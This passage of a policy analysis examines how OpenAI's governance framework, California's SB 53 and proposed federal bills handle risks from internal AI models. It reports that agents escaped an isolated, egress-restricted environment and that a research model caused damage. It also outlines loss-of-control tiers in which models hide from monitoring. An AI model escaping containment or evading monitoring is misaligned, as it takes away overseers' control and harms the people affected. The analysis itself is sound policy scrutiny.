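In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is intended to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. It applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. SB 53 is worded more broadly. It requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and gives models that circumvent oversight as one example.

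In the document, OpenAI sorts the risk of losing control into three tiers. A model reaches the highest tier when it outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, works autonomously for long periods, and can hide well enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself, and it does not specify how much research autonomy a model may have at each tier.

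OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* goes further in one respect, because its rules for models with Critical capabilities also cover models the company never releases. But OpenAI designated the newer document as its official framework under SB 53, and the state can seek a penalty when a developer violates its official framework. California may therefore be unable to directly enforce OpenAI's stronger promise about unreleased models. A law that penalizes companies for breaking their promises but sets few minimum standards gives them a reason to promise less.

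The document also states that OpenAI runs its models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing traffic by default. Two months later, agents got out of such an environment. To win a penalty for the escape, the state would have to show that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework. OpenAI could answer that it had followed the framework but the isolation had failed.

After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted lawmakers to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may well have changed its mind about the danger, but it was also already paying for new safeguards and delays, and stricter rules would impose similar costs on its rivals.

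### Investigations after the 2026 incidents

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The most direct accusation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which said OpenAI had released its latest models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint concerns released models, so even a successful case would not test the rules on internal use.

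California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which covers the 15 states' request in August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says OpenAI had "released" the model involved, although an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

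When California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, the first page of his complaint cited the older unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, though the unfair competition claim could still draw on SB 53. The older laws suit the case better because they do not require 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. His office's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This objection to making others bear the losses applies whether or not OpenAI releases the model.

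### Federal proposals

The federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of advanced AI would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. This requirement goes far beyond what California can ask for and would apply to at least some internal models. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying models that don't comply, and it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. According to Kwon and Casper, a developer could keep a powerful model for its own research for years, in breach of the duty to cooperate, without the government finding out.

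President Trump's approach relies more on the companies. Duball reported in October that developers were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had set out. Self-regulation would leave decisions about research autonomy largely with the developers, as they are now.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be especially hard to show for a model in internal use, because the developer would hold nearly all the evidence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

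The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The final wording matters for internal use because the federal law could override SB 53. If Congress replaced the state rules with duties that began only when a model was released, developers would no longer have to send California even a confidential summary of what their research agents might do.
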